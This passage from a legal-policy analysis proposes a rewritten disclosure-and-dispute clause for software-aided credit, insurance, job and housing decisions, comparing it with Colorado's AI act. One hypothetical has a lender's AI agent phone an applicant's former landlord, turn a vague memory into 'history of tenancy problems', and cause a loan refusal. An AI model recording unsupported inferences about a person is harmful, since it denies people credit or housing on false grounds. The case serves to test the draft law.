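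Colorado chose a weak version of the third option. From January 2028, the attorney general must report every year on enforcement actions and on the chances companies got to fix violations. But the act repeals this reporting duty on 1 January 2030, so the legislature will probably receive only two reports. Neither report has to assess whether the act's definitions still fit the systems in use. A more useful report would list data that companies relied on during the year but that the law's examples don't mention. An agency could compile it from a sample of the required records.

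### The clause rewritten

Draft 2 applies the first six steps. An outcome test and a review date would need sections of their own.

> (1) This section applies when a decision maker uses software to help decide whether, or on what terms, an individual gets credit, insurance, a job or a home, unless the decision maker shows that the software made no difference. It does not apply to arithmetic that the individual can repeat from the notice. (2) The decision maker must keep for four years all information about the individual that the software received or produced, from any source, and a record of where each item came from. (3) After a refusal or an offer on worse terms, the decision maker must send the individual a notice of the main reasons, with the facts and inferences behind them, and must supply copies on request. (4) The individual may dispute any fact or inference. The decision maker must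 then correct wrong facts, drop any statement about the individual's past or character that only the software supports, recalculate any prediction, and decide again. (5) Suppliers and vendors must give the decision maker what it needs to comply. A decision maker that cannot comply may not rely on the software.

Even if A's lender used a score, the two drafts give A different rights:

| Information | Draft 1 | Draft 2 |
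|---|---|---|
| (a) Credit bureau file | Copy and correction | Copy and correction |
| (b) Bank transactions | Copy and correction, including the aggregator's labels | The same, and also labels that the lender added |
| (c) Device and hour | Nothing | Copy and correction |
| (d) College, typed by A | Nothing | Copy and correction |
| (e) Web search summary | Probably nothing, because the lender's system wrote it | Copy; the lender must support the bankruptcy or drop it |

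Suppose the lender later replaces its system with an AI agent, which neither draft mentions. The agent finds A's former landlord in the bank transactions and phones him. He remembers "some trouble about the rent", the agent writes "history of tenancy problems", and the lender refuses the loan.

Draft 1 doesn't help A, because the agent produced no score and the landlord isn't a data supplier in any ordinary sense. The call also created information that wasn't in any record before. Under Draft 2, the lender must state the reason, and A can see what the agent asked and what the landlord answered. A can then show twelve months of payments. Unless the landlord or a document backs up the agent's note, the lender must drop it and decide again.

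The phone call also exposes problems in Draft 2. Some states forbid recording a call without everyone's consent, so the only record may be the agent's own account of the conversation. Landlords may refuse to speak if tenants can read their answers. The FCRA lets agencies withhold the names of people they interview for investigative reports, and Draft 2 could include a similar exception. That would protect a neighbor, but A had only one landlord and would know who had answered. If a loan officer made the call and decided without software, Draft 2 wouldn't apply. A drafter who finds that unacceptable could have any refusal trigger the rule, though this would burden people who decide by hand.

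### How such a rule still fails

A vendor can disclaim the purpose that triggers the rule. Colorado's act excludes a chat tool if nobody markets or intends it for the listed decisions and its terms of use forbid them. The exclusion probably does not apply if a lender sets up a chatbot to vet applicants, because the lender intends that use. It is less clear whether it applies if a loan officer casually asks a chatbot about A. A vendor is probably using the disclaimer to avoid the rule if it forbids lending decisions but has lenders as customers and has never closed an account for breaking the ban.

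Human review can become a formality. Crenshaw writes that Colorado's act requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, but the act also bars reviewers from simply defaulting to the software and requires that they have enough information to understand the main factors behind its output. A reviewer who agrees with the software 998 times in 1,000 may be approving its decisions without checking them, or the software may be good. An auditor can test the review better by planting errors, such as adding a stranger's bankruptcy to 50 files. If the reviewers catch only three, the review is nominal.

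A notice can be specific and still useless. Colorado's August draft rejects "internal standards or policies" as a reason but accepts "health condition information", which doesn't tell people which condition counted against them or whether the record is right. A regulator can look for vague notices by counting how many different texts a company sends. If a system uses thousands of features and 10,000 refused applicants received the same six sentences, those sentences probably don't give the real reasons.

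Records can also be too large to inspect. If an agent reads 50 pages about each applicant, storing the text costs almost nothing, but a person who needs two minutes a page would spend 100 minutes on one file and about 16,700 hours on 10,000 refusals, a year's work for eight people. A company has this problem if it answers an applicant's request with hundreds of unsorted pages, or if its own staff can't point to the item behind a stated reason. The rule can require the company to link each reason to the items that support it. A regulator could then check the linked items in a random sample of files, and read a few complete files to see whether the company left anything out.
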